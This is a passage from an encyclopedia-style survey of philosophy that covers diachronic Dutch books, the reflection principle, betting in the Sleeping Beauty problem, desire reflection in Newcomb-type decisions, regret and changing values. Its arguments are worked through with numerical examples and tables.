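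Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* accepts this objection and denies that Lena faces a sure loss. The bookmaker has to know whether her later credence is 0.99 to decide whether to offer the third bet. If he wrongly concludes that she hasn't taken the drug, he won't offer it, and Lena will collect 50 cents if she can't fly. Rescorla is not persuaded by the reply that it is only fair to let the bookmaker know Lena's credence, since she will know it herself. He doubts that people know themselves so well. For example, a defence lawyer who is almost sure that his client is guilty may convince himself that he thinks otherwise.

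Rescorla also proves that no set of bets guarantees a bookmaker a profit from someone whose credences obey the probability axioms and who conditionalizes on whichever of several mutually exclusive propositions she becomes certain of. This holds even if she violates reflection and even if the proposition is false. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone who updates in any other way. If Lena became certain that her credence in F was 0.99 and conditionalized on this, her credence in F would actually be 0.01. She would be wrong about her own credence, but she would refuse the third bet.

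This is a good reason to treat the two principles differently. But it doesn't help Lena much if LSQ raises her confidence without giving her evidence, because then she won't conditionalize. Rescorla also grants, for the sake of argument, that the bets would work against someone who saw no possibility of misjudging her later credence, but thinks no such person exists.

According to Zollman and Dorst, van Fraassen responded in 2023 by objecting that people who didn't know their own credences could end up saying that something is 40% likely while having no idea how likely they think it is. They answer that this sounds absurd only if the speaker knows that "40%" expresses her credence. She could sensibly say that she isn't sure what she thinks, and that 40% is her best guess.

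### Bettors who do not know their own credences

Zollman and Dorst (December 2024) examine how much depends on this kind of self-knowledge. Their agent is the one who has credence 0.5 in heads but an expected later credence of 0.75, because she will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads but stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Raising her present credence to 0.75 wouldn't remove the mismatch. If she still expected to keep her present credence after tails, her expected later credence would rise to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. Her present and expected later credences would be equal only if she were already certain of heads.

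It may seem that after tails she could simply notice that she wasn't certain of heads, and conclude that the coin had landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who would fail to do this:

- The *unstable* agent will know her own credences but will have changed her mind about how she responds to evidence. Today she is sure that she would notice heads. After tails, she will have credence 0.5 that the coin landed heads and she failed to notice.
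- The *non-introspective* agent is still sure that she would notice heads, but she won't know her own credences. After tails, she will have credence 0.5 that the coin landed heads and that she is certain it did.

They then consider three betting set-ups. In the first, the agent posts a price each day for a $1 ticket on heads, equal to her credence, and the bookmaker can buy or sell at that price. Today he buys one ticket for 50 cents. If she posts $1 tomorrow, the coin landed heads, so he does nothing and collects $1 on his ticket. If she posts 50 cents, it landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets for 50 cents each. She loses 50 cents either way.

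In the second set-up, the bookmaker names the prices and can see which bets she accepts. Today he buys ten tickets from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she accepts, he knows the coin landed heads, and his nine remaining tickets leave her with an overall loss of $4.99. If she refuses, he knows it landed tails, so he sells her twenty tickets for $10 and she loses $5 overall.

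In the third, he must decide today what he will offer on both days, whatever she does in the meantime. He can still take money from the unstable agent:

| | Heads, and she notices | Heads, but she doesn't notice | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she is sure the middle column won't happen, so the first bet looks worth 50 cents to her. After tails, she will think the middle column is as likely as the last, and the second bet will look worth $2. If the coin lands heads, she will accept the second bet because she has nothing to lose. Zollman and Dorst conclude that this agent is incoherent because she loses in all three set-ups.

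The non-introspective agent can avoid the first two. When she is about to post 50 cents, or has just refused to pay 99 cents, she can infer from her own behaviour that the coin landed tails. But then her credence in heads drops to 0 and she no longer violates reflection. If she doesn't learn from what she does, she loses money, as the unstable agent does.

In the third set-up she is safe even if she learns nothing about herself. Suppose today's bet costs her $1 after heads and wins her $1 after tails. To profit after tails, the bookmaker needs a second bet that costs her more than $1 if the coin landed tails. With a credence of 0.5, she will accept it only if it pays more than $1 if the coin landed heads. But he must offer her the same bet after heads, when she will be certain of winning it, and her winnings will more than cover the first loss. Reversing today's bet doesn't help him, because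 he would then need a second bet that loses her money after heads, and she won't accept one. He avoids this problem with the unstable agent by promising the $7 in a situation that won't arise.

More generally, you are immune to Dutch books of this third kind exactly when you *value* your later credences, Zollman and Dorst's term for being willing to leave any decision to your later self. The non-introspective agent has good reason to do so, because tomorrow she will either have the same credence as today or be certain of the truth. She could satisfy reflection by ignoring the coin and staying at 0.5 whatever happened, but she would then make worse decisions after heads. So you can sometimes fail to match a later self and still want it to decide.

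Zollman and Dorst leave open which set-up is the fairest test. They think it depends on how reliably people act on their credences. If someone's choices are partly random, she may accept an even-money bet on something she thinks is only 40% likely, so she can't infer her credence from her choice. But randomness also makes it harder to say what a Dutch book is, because even someone with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails might escape an otherwise certain loss by refusing a bet at random.

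### Betting with Sleeping Beauty

Beauty doesn't know what day it is, so for the contest to be fair, the bookmaker must not know either. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, offers a Dutch book against halfers that the bookmaker can carry out while sleeping, waking and losing his memory just as Beauty does.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
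| Each awakening: she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 on heads | +$10 | −$10, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer seems bound to consider both bets fair. A thirder will refuse the second, because on waking she expects to lose $3.33 on it.

Whether the halfer accepts the bets depends on how she makes decisions. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about, whereas *evidential decision theory* also counts what the act would be evidence for. If the coin landed tails, Beauty wakes up twice in the same state of mind, so buying a ticket now is evidence that she buys one on the other day too. An evidential halfer therefore expects to gain $10 on heads or lose $20 on tails, and she should refuse because she considers the two equally likely. *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty* (Draper and Pust 2008) uses this point, which Arntzenius had made earlier, to show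 that Hitchcock's bets don't work against evidential halfers.

Evidential reasoning, by contrast, exposes a thirder to a sure loss because she counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and again in the payoff. Suppose that each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Counting both tails wins, she expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or 33 cents, so she accepts. If she also made a fair bet on Sunday that wins $2.50 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails, she will lose 50 cents however the coin lands.

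Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains that the two make the same bets. The thirder doubles the probability of tails, while the evidential halfer doubles the payoff. Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes up.

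There is also a supposed Dutch book against causal thirders, but Hitchcock described it as an example of an unfair one. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads. On Monday, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails. She loses $5 either way, but only if nobody offers her the second ticket again on Tuesday, so the bookmaker needs to know which day it is. If Beauty knew that he offered this ticket only on Mondays, she would infer that it was Monday, return to a credence of 1/2 in tails and refuse the ticket.

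Lewis's followers don't have this excuse. Once the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Draper and Pust point out that a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can exploit this change. On Sunday she will pay $15 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails, and on Monday she will pay $20 for one that pays $30 if it lands heads. She spends $35 and gets back $30 however the coin lands. Evidential reasoning doesn't prevent this loss. Double halfers avoid it because their credence in heads stays at 1/2, so they refuse the second ticket.

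Even if Hitchcock's bets make causal halfers lose, that may not show that their credences are wrong. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares Beauty to someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. Suppose that on each awakening, the bookmaker charges $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. If Beauty is a halfer, buying the ticket now improves her expected result by $10, whatever she does on the other day. But if she buys it on every awakening, she expects, as of Sunday, to lose $10. She would prefer to refuse every time, but she controls only one choice at a time. On this account, her loss comes from her situation rather than from irrationality.

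*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) instead defends the halfer position by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. The betting evidence otherwise tends to favour thirders. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) finds that in a class of problems that includes typical Dutch books, causal thirders always maximize their overall expected winnings, while causal halfers sometimes don't. But this result assumes causal decision theory, and Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a Dutch book against that theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021).

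### When Beauty sees a colour or a coin

Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential decision theorists uses a version of the story in which Beauty wakes up on both days. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes up in a white room, it could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, so both have credence 2/3 that the second coin landed on "opposite".

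| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bet in each white or black room | −$24 | +$9, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Everyone finds the first bet attractive. A causal decision theorist refuses the second, since she expects to lose 1/3 × $24 − 2/3 × $9, or $2. An evidential decision theorist in a white room takes her choice as a sign that she would choose the same in a black one. She therefore expects to gain 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24, or $4, and accepts. She mistakenly counts the other room's bet only when it wins. It would lose if Monday's room were black and Tuesday's grey, but she can rule that out because her room is white.

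She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right.

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) gives double halfers a problem that arises before anyone makes a bet. Under the *Halfer Rule*, a natural generalization of their view, Beauty discards the possible worlds that her evidence rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Suppose she wakes up on both Monday and Tuesday, and researchers have tossed two fair coins. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which one she is looking at. She sees heads. What should her credence be that the coins match?

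Her credence that the coins match should surely be 1/2, as it was on Sunday. But seeing heads rules out only the world where both coins landed tails. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coins match in one of them, so the Halfer Rule gives 1/3. It gives the same answer if she sees tails. When the researchers then tell her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2. Double halfers never violated reflection in the original story, but here they do so twice, and the second time Beauty is awake throughout and forgets nothing. A thirder's credence stays at 1/2.

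Conitzer doesn't attach bets to this example, but they are easy to add. Before she learns the day, a causal decision theorist who follows the Halfer Rule would sell for $10 a ticket that pays $30 if the coins match. A few minutes later, once she knows the day, she would buy it back for $15. The bookmaker needs no information that she lacks.

A halfer can avoid the Halfer Rule by treating her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings, which gives a credence of 1/2 here. But if the researchers woke her only on days when that day's coin landed heads, the same method would give 1/3. Her credence after seeing heads would then depend on what the researchers would have done if the coin had landed tails.

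### What a bettor's loss can diagnose

The man who forgets that he ate spaghetti can lose money to a bookmaker even though his opinion is reasonable both before and after he forgets. Tonight he would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if he is eating spaghetti tonight, and in a year he would sell it for 10 cents, losing 90 cents. The loss shows that his two prices don't match, but it doesn't show that either is wrong. He can avoid it by keeping the ticket or writing down what he ate.

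A loss also doesn't show which of two opinions to change. Lena's later credence is the faulty one, so she should keep her present credence and make sure she can't bet while drugged. The small-town scientist expects good evidence against her hypothesis and still refuses to lower her credence. She could lose money in the same way, but she should change her present credence. To tell the two cases apart, we have to ask how the later opinion will arise, just as we would if there were no bets.

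A sure loss can depend on what the bookmaker knows or how the bettor makes decisions, so the bettor's credences may not be to blame. The prisoner with two clocks will be less confident of heads at 11:30 if the slower clock is right, but a bookmaker can be sure of profiting from this only if he knows when it is 11:30. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, halfers and thirders have the same credences, and only those who reason evidentially lose. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, similarly denies that the Dutch books against halfers undermine the standard case for conditionalization.

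The loss is much harder to excuse when the bettor has forgotten nothing, knows as much as the bookmaker and has no reason to expect her judgment to get worse. Lewis's follower is in this position when she learns it is Monday. The follower of the Halfer Rule who pays $15 for a ticket she has just sold for $10 is in the same position.

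## How to carry the test over from beliefs to desires

Someone can lose money predictably even if her credences never change. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) imagines a customer who gets orange juice from a stand every morning unless she changes the order. Today she would rather have coffee the day after tomorrow, and she would pay 10 cents to switch. She also knows that tomorrow she will prefer juice for that same morning and be willing to pay 10 cents to switch back. The merchant can charge her for both switches, leaving her 20 cents poorer with the juice she would have had anyway.

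As with Dutch books for belief, she can avoid the loss by looking ahead and refusing the first trade. Arntzenius still found the foreseeable reversal worrying. He compared it to preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which seems irrational even in someone who refuses the trades that would exploit it.

### Desire reflection and its weak form

The customer violates desire reflection. With Des₀ for present desirability and Des₁ for later desirability, the principle is

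Des₀(X) = E₀[Des₁(X)].

Desirability has no natural unit or zero point, so Arntzenius requires only that some permissible way of assigning the numbers make the two sides equal. The customer still fails the test, because her ranking of coffee and juice is sure to reverse, and stretching or shifting a scale never reverses a ranking.

The principle allows people to foresee changes in their tastes. Suppose Nora likes bananas better than oranges today but knows that tomorrow she will like oranges better. She can already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch, because she wants to enjoy the lunch and knows which fruit she will enjoy more. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it. In that case, she is overlooking something now, will make a mistake tomorrow, or will have different basic values by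 then.

Arntzenius's argument needs only weak desire reflection, in which the agent's utilities stay fixed and only her information changes.

To support the weak principle, he imagines a friend who started with the same credences and utilities as you and has since learned more. The friend can't tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you on what to do. Surely you should take his advice. A later self who differs from you only in having more information is in the same position, so you should trust her assessment of your options too.

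The argument is most convincing when the friend would give the same advice whatever he had learned, since you can then follow it without hearing it. Otherwise you have to average over the things he might have learned. A friend who had seen Nora's barometer would recommend the picnic if the barometer had held steady and the museum if it had fallen. Until she hears from him, she should prefer the picnic, even though there is an even chance that he would advise against it. If she can wait for his advice, she will get the better option either way, and her expected utility rises from 6 to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5.

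### Newcomb's problem

Arntzenius used the weak principle against evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence for as well as what it brings about. His test case was a version of *Newcomb's problem*. Mary can take box A alone or take both box A and box B. Box B contains $1. A predictor has put $10 in box A if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. She thinks he is 90% reliable, whichever she chooses. If dollars measure her utility, evidential decision theory gives these ratings:

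- Box A alone: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Both boxes: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

Now suppose Mary types her choice into a computer, and the game-master will read it an hour later and pay her. In the meantime, she sees what is in the boxes. She is no longer completely sure what she typed, so she can still compare the two options.

| | Box A alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 9 | 2 |
| After seeing that box A is empty | 0 | 1 |
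| After seeing $10 in box A | 10 | 11 |

Whatever she sees, she will hope that she typed "both". She knows this before she looks, yet at that point she prefers box A alone by a wide margin.

Arntzenius argued that Mary can sensibly rate an act that is already in the past, because she still has credences and utilities, so the formula still gives each option a rating. The example doesn't depend on her poor memory. Mary could instead share a bank account with Rosie, who makes the choice, and see the boxes without knowing what Rosie chose.

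The size of the mismatch depends on what Mary expects to do. If she is sure she will take box A alone, she thinks there is a 90% chance that it contains $10. Her expected later rating for taking both is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, but her present rating is 2. If she is sure she will take both, her expected later rating for taking box A alone is only 1, but her present rating is 9.

The mismatch arises because an evidential rating weights each possible content of box A by its probability given the act, while the expected later rating uses its unconditional probability. Belief reflection ensures that Mary's unconditional credences match their expected later values, but it doesn't ensure this for her credences conditional on her own acts.

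Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a sophisticated agent can examine her own beliefs and desires, after which her choice would give her no further evidence about the boxes. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this reply succeeds on an adequate account of rational deliberation. Mary would then prefer taking both boxes even before looking, as causal decision theory recommends.

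### Why causal decision theory passes

Causal decision theory starts from a list of *causal situations*, which are the different ways in which outcomes might depend on what the agent does. It rates an act within each situation K and averages the results, using the agent's unconditional credences:

CU(A) = Σ P₀(K) × [Σ P₀(O | A and K) × U(O)].

The inner sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the utility of each. Mary's causal situations are that box A is empty and that it contains $10. If her credence that it contains $10 is p, she rates taking box A alone at 10p and taking both at 10p + 1. Looking in the box changes only p, which will become either 0 or 1, and by belief reflection the expected value of her later credence equals her current one. If p is 0.5 now, her current ratings are 5 and 6. After she looks, they will be either 0 and 1 or 10 and 11, with equal probability,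 so their expected values are also 5 and 6.

The same reasoning applies whenever an act and a causal situation together determine the outcome. If the outcome depends partly on chance, they may determine only how probable each outcome is. Arntzenius proved that a causal decision theorist still satisfies the weak principle for information available before the act, as long as her causal situations are detailed enough to fix those chances. The proof assumes that the information concerns the world up to the time of the act. She can learn from such information which situation she is in but, once she takes that as given, it has no further bearing on the outcome. For example, a gambler who knows that a roulette wheel is fair learns nothing about the next spin from the previous ones. The proof doesn't cover what she learns by seeing where the ball lands.

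### Schwarz's lottery

In *Desire Reflection* (2008), Schwarz replied that the same mismatch arises without a predictor. Suppose Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, she still has a 0.01% chance of winning through an administrative error. Later, after forgetting whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won.

| | Buy | Don't buy |
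|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | $499 | $0.10 |
| After learning that she won | $999 | $1,000 |
| After learning that she lost | −$1 | $0 |

Either way, she will hope that she saved the dollar. If she is sure now that she will buy a ticket, her expected later rating for not buying is about $500, although she now rates it at 10 cents. Mary is obviously right to buy the ticket. Schwarz concluded that desire reflection fails even for agents who respond perfectly to evidence, and that it can be reasonable to do something you are certain you will later hope you didn't do.

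He distinguished this principle from a conditional form, which survives:

Des₀(X | Des₁(X) = r) = r.

Schwarz takes the desirability of one thing given another to be the desirability of both together. Mary will later rate not buying at $1,000 only if she wins. Not buying and later giving it that rating therefore amounts to winning without paying, which is worth $1,000 to her now.

Schwarz derived the conditional form for desires from the one for beliefs. If Mary knows that she will rate an option at r because she will have responded properly to new evidence, she can infer that such evidence exists and should already rate the option at r.

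With beliefs, the conditional form implies the expectation form by the law of total probability, but desirability doesn't obey a similar law. To get Mary's present rating for not buying, we must weight the two later ratings by her chances of winning and losing *if she doesn't buy*: 0.0001 × $1,000 + 0.9999 × $0 = $0.10. Desire reflection instead uses her overall chance of winning, which is close to 50% if she expects to buy.

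The conditional form of the test is too weak to settle Newcomb's problem. Mary will later rate taking both boxes at 11 only if box A contains $10. If she supposes now that it does, she also rates taking both at 11, so she passes the test even if she follows evidential decision theory and takes only box A.

### Which evidence should count?

The restriction to information available before the act answers Schwarz's example. Mary can't find out whether she has won until after she has decided about the ticket, and the result depends partly on that decision. The contents of box A, however, don't depend on her choice, and someone could have shown them to her beforehand. The lottery therefore doesn't undermine Arntzenius's proof, but his original statement of weak desire reflection needs the restriction because it covers all conditionalizing.

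A causal decision theorist can sometimes handle even the lottery result. Suppose the ticket on the counter is already a winner or a loser, and Mary is sure she will buy it. If she learns that she won, she will conclude that the ticket was a winner and that she would almost certainly have won nothing without it. She will rate buying at $999 and not buying at 10 cents. If she learns that she lost, she will rate buying at −$1 and not buying at 10 cents. Her ratings average to $499 for buying and 10 cents for not buying, the same as before. She might still be pleased to discover that she had never bought a ticket, but she won't think that not buying would have been the better choice.

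Schwarz later drew a similar distinction in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. He says the principle fails if a preference is about which news would be more welcome, but finds it highly plausible if a preference is about which act is more worth choosing. He also finds the argument from the better-informed friend persuasive and uses it to defend taking both boxes.

Restricting the timing doesn't quite work, however, because information about the future could arrive before the act. In another of Arntzenius's examples, Mary is 90% confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Her expected return is 70 cents on the Yankees bet and −70 cents on the Red Sox bet. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Whichever she is told, the Red Sox bet then looks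 better, because it wins more or loses less than the Yankees bet. An evidential decision theorist therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal decision theorist who considers which team will win still bets on the Yankees, provided she has no opinion about which bet she will choose. Arntzenius used the case to answer the complaint that evidential decision theorists end up richer in Newcomb's problem.

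*Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that those events themselves cause. David Lewis thought that decisions made with such foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of causal decision theory that faces no new threat from them.

Arif Ahmed uses foreknowledge to argue against the principle itself. In Schwarz's version of his example, you can spend your money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink. You should clearly buy the armour. But suppose a time traveller first tells you whether you will survive. If you will die, the armour seems a waste of money, and if you will survive, it seems unnecessary. So a friend who knew whether you would survive would advise against the armour in either case, and you should ignore him.

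Schwarz denies that the advice would be so clear. If you know that you will die and decide not to buy armour, you should think it likely that you will die in an attack that armour would have stopped, so you can hardly be content with your decision. If you know that you will survive and you care about injuries, you should still buy the armour. He suspects that people's intuitions about this case divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. If so, the case can't settle the dispute.

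The windshield example in Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* points to a better restriction. An extortionist promises to smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether she will return to a broken windshield or an intact one, she would rather have kept her $10. But she should pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact and a new one costs $1,000. Reasoning case by case works only if her choice doesn't influence which case is actual. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* builds this condition into a version of the sure-thing principle that orthodox causal decision theory satisfies. The same condition excludes the lottery result, the predictor's announcement and the time traveller's report, but not the contents of box A.

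An evidential decision theorist can reasonably ask why causal influence should be the test. She could instead restrict the principle to evidence whose probability doesn't depend on what she does. The two sets of weights would then be the same, so she would always satisfy the principle, and the contents of box A would no longer count. The weak principle therefore can't persuade someone who doesn't already think causal independence is what matters.

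The friend gives two-boxers some independent support, since he can see that taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever is in box A. But even this support assumes that options have objective values, meaning values in light of all the facts. Ahmed and Spencer (2020), in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable*, argue that evidential decision theory is incompatible with objective values. They disagree about what follows, and one is inclined to conclude that options have no objective values.

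### Choosing what you will regret

Satisfying weak desire reflection doesn't guarantee a life without regret. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) discusses Andy Egan's example of a person deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. About the choice to shoot, 80% of people with the lesion would do it and always miss, while only 10% of everyone else would do it and never miss. Killing the despot is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and holding fire 0.

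Your credence that you have the lesion starts at 0.2, so the causal rating for shooting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If you decide to shoot, that decision is evidence that you have the lesion. Your credence rises to 2/3 and the rating falls to about −16.7, so you will wish you had decided not to. If you decide to hold fire, your credence falls to about 0.05 and the rating rises to about 7.9, so you will wish you had decided to shoot.

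You are certain to regret your decision, but weak desire reflection still holds. At the start, there is a 24% chance that you will shoot, so the expected later rating for shooting is 0.24 × (−16.7) + 0.76 × 7.9 = 2.

Arntzenius thought that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. Joyce accepts weak desire reflection but rejects this further demand. He agrees that you shouldn't shoot straight away, because noticing that you favour shooting is evidence about the lesion. Once you have accounted for all such evidence, your credence that you have the lesion settles at 0.25, both options have a value of 0, and you may choose either.

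You will still regret your choice, but you can't tell beforehand whether the regret will be *warranted*, meaning that it would remain appropriate if you knew whether you had the lesion. If you shoot, there is a 25% chance that you lose 30 when you could have avoided it. If you don't, there is a 75% chance that you miss a gain of 10. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the missed gain are equal. Joyce's definition excludes regrets that depend on knowing how things turned out, such as Mary's wish that she had saved her dollar.

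For Joyce, foreseen regret matters when you learn something from it that changes how you rate your options now. If an expert says that you will bitterly regret eating a certain pepper, you have learned that it is painfully hot and should not eat it. In the despot case, you have already allowed for what you would learn about the lesion from each decision, so counting the regret as well would count that information twice.

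Arntzenius hoped to avoid regret with *mixed decisions*, which he tentatively understood as settling on how likely one is to do each act. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects with a game show example. The host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees that you won't open, and you get an extra $10 for opening box A. Under Arntzenius's method, you would open box A with probability 11/20 and value this plan at $55. But if the host foresees which box you will actually open, you are sure to miss the $100, and the plan is worth only $5.50. Once you had settled on the plan, you would prefer opening either box outright to following it. Plommer tentatively sides with Joyce.

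Joyce's own rule, to maximize causal expected utility once you have considered all the available evidence, is also open to dispute. Spencer and Wells describe a choice among an envelope containing $40 and two boxes containing $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected you to take one of the boxes, he put the whole $100 in the other. If he expected you to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells hold that you must take the envelope, even though you can then be confident that either box would have paid $10 more. Joyce's rule never recommends the envelope because, whatever your credences, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. The envelope seems the sensible choice, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on causal ratings when someone is predicting your choice to frustrate it.

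### Applying the principle

Weak desire reflection is the form to use in most decisions, with the options rated by what they would bring about. The average should cover only evidence about things the choice can't influence. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam that is equally likely to be easy or hard. She values passing at 100 and studying at −10. If she studies, her chance of passing is 0.9 on an easy exam and 0.6 on a hard one. If she doesn't, the chances are 0.5 and 0.1.

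| | Study | Don't study |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 65 | 30 |
| After learning that the exam is easy | 80 | 50 |
| After learning that the exam is hard | 50 | 10 |
| After learning only that she passed | 90 | 100 |
| After learning only that she failed | −10 | 0 |

She can't influence how hard the exam is, so she should compare her present ratings with the two rows about difficulty. Those rows average to 65 and 30, as they should. The last two rows give the value of each combination of study and result. They make studying look like a mistake whether she passes or fails, but only because they leave out its effect on her chance of passing.

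An evidential decision theorist would get the same answer here, since deciding to study is no evidence of how hard the exam will be. The two theories give different answers only when an act is evidence about something it can't affect, as in Newcomb's problem.

The conditional form is still useful for checking whether the later self's judgment is sound. Suppose the student learns that by tomorrow she will rate studying at only 20. If she would not adopt that rating now, even supposing that she will hold it tomorrow, she must expect the change to come from something other than a proper response to evidence. She should then find out whether she is likely to be tired, forgetful or under someone's influence before letting her later self decide.

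## How to weigh a later self who will hold different values

Weak desire reflection covers an agent whose information changes while her utilities stay fixed, but people's utilities also change over a lifetime. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, after watching friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with their friends. A person who foresees such a change must decide which values should guide her choice. The answer depends largely on whether she would come to hold the new values by learning.

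### Values as beliefs about what is good

Many new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. Taken literally, this means there are facts about how good each outcome is, and they have discovered one. Pettigrew calls someone who takes this view of all values an *objectivist*. Objectivists hold that a person's utility for an outcome is her expectation of its objective utility. Her utilities change only because her credences about objective utility change, so belief reflection applies to those credences.

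Pettigrew proves a theorem from two assumptions. One is belief reflection, applied on the supposition that the agent does a certain act. The other is an *independence principle*: on the same supposition, the state of the world has no bearing on which utility function is the objectively correct one. It is then supposed to follow that

V₀(a) = Σ P₀ᵃ(my later credences will be Pᵢ) × Vᵢ(a).

V₀(a) is the value she now gives to act a, Vᵢ(a) is the value she would give it if her later credences were Pᵢ, and P₀ᵃ is her present credence function on the supposition that she does a. In words, her present value for an act equals her expected later value for it, so she can use either to decide.

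In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She is indifferent now, but she knows that by 30 she will either admire the soldier's life or disapprove of it, and that the two are equally likely whether or not she enlists. She considers two candidates for the correct utility function.

| | Enlist | Don't enlist |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if the first function is correct | 9 | 5 |
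| Utility if the second function is correct | 1 | 5 |
| Value at 20, with credence 0.5 in each | 5 | 5 |
| Value at 30, with credence 0.9 in the first | 8.2 | 5 |
| Value at 30, with credence 0.9 in the second | 1.8 | 5 |

Her expected later value for enlisting is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, which matches her present value. Pettigrew's 2018 draft gives 1.8 and 8.2 as the later values of not enlisting, but both utility functions put civilian life at 5, so its value can't change. Her expected later value matches her present value whichever option the two figures are assigned to.

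Effie's two evaluations agree, but it still matters whether she will have learned anything by 30. If she will have, and the army would take her at that age, she should wait. She would then enlist only if she had come to admire the life, so the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6. If her tastes will only drift, the choice she makes at 30 is worth no more to her now than the one she could make today.

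The proof has a gap. The independence principle concerns only present credences, but one step also treats the state and the utility function as independent in each set of *later* credences, and evidence can make them dependent. Suppose there are two states and two utility functions, and the agent has a credence of 1/4 in each combination. An act is worth 12 if state 1 goes with utility function 1 and nothing otherwise, so its present value is 3. The agent will then learn whether "state 1 or utility function 1" is true. The probability that it is true is 3/4, and in that case her credence in each will be 2/3, but her credence in both together will be only 1/3. Pettigrew's formula multiplies the separate credences and gives the act a later value of 2/3 × 2/3 × 12, or about 5.33. If the disjunction is false, the act is worth nothing. The expected later value is therefore 4, not 3.

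Requiring independence of the later credences as well would close the gap, but it is better for the agent to use her credence in each combination of state and utility function. The later value is then 1/3 × 12 = 4, its expectation is 3, and the theorem assumes only belief reflection.

### Fernando and Franklin

Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he accepts, he can't reverse the decision. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. An objectivist will say that Fernando is now fairly sure charity is the better use of the money and foresees becoming fairly sure that it isn't. Under belief reflection, he should change his mind today and turn the offer down.

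Pettigrew thinks Fernando should join. On the natural reading of the case, his later credences will be irrational and he will reach them irrationally, so he need not defer to them. But that reading assumes a lot, since another twenty years as a father might teach Fernando something about what his children need. If he expects it to, he is in the position of Briggs's small-town scientist and should already be less sure about charity. To dismiss his later view, he needs a separate reason to distrust it, such as having watched older relatives grow less generous without being able to say why.

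Fernando's partner, Franklin, now ranks health charities above educational ones and knows that he will later reverse that ranking. He can't dismiss his later view, because he thinks both rankings and the shift between them are reasonable. Pettigrew compares him to someone whose evidence supports any credence from 0.44 to 0.47 in a stock market crash, and who knows that her credence will drift from 0.45 to 0.46 over the next two hours without new evidence. She doesn't seem obliged to move to 0.46 at once. Hedden's assumption that a body of evidence supports only one credence would rule such cases out, as would Spohn's no-neutrality condition.

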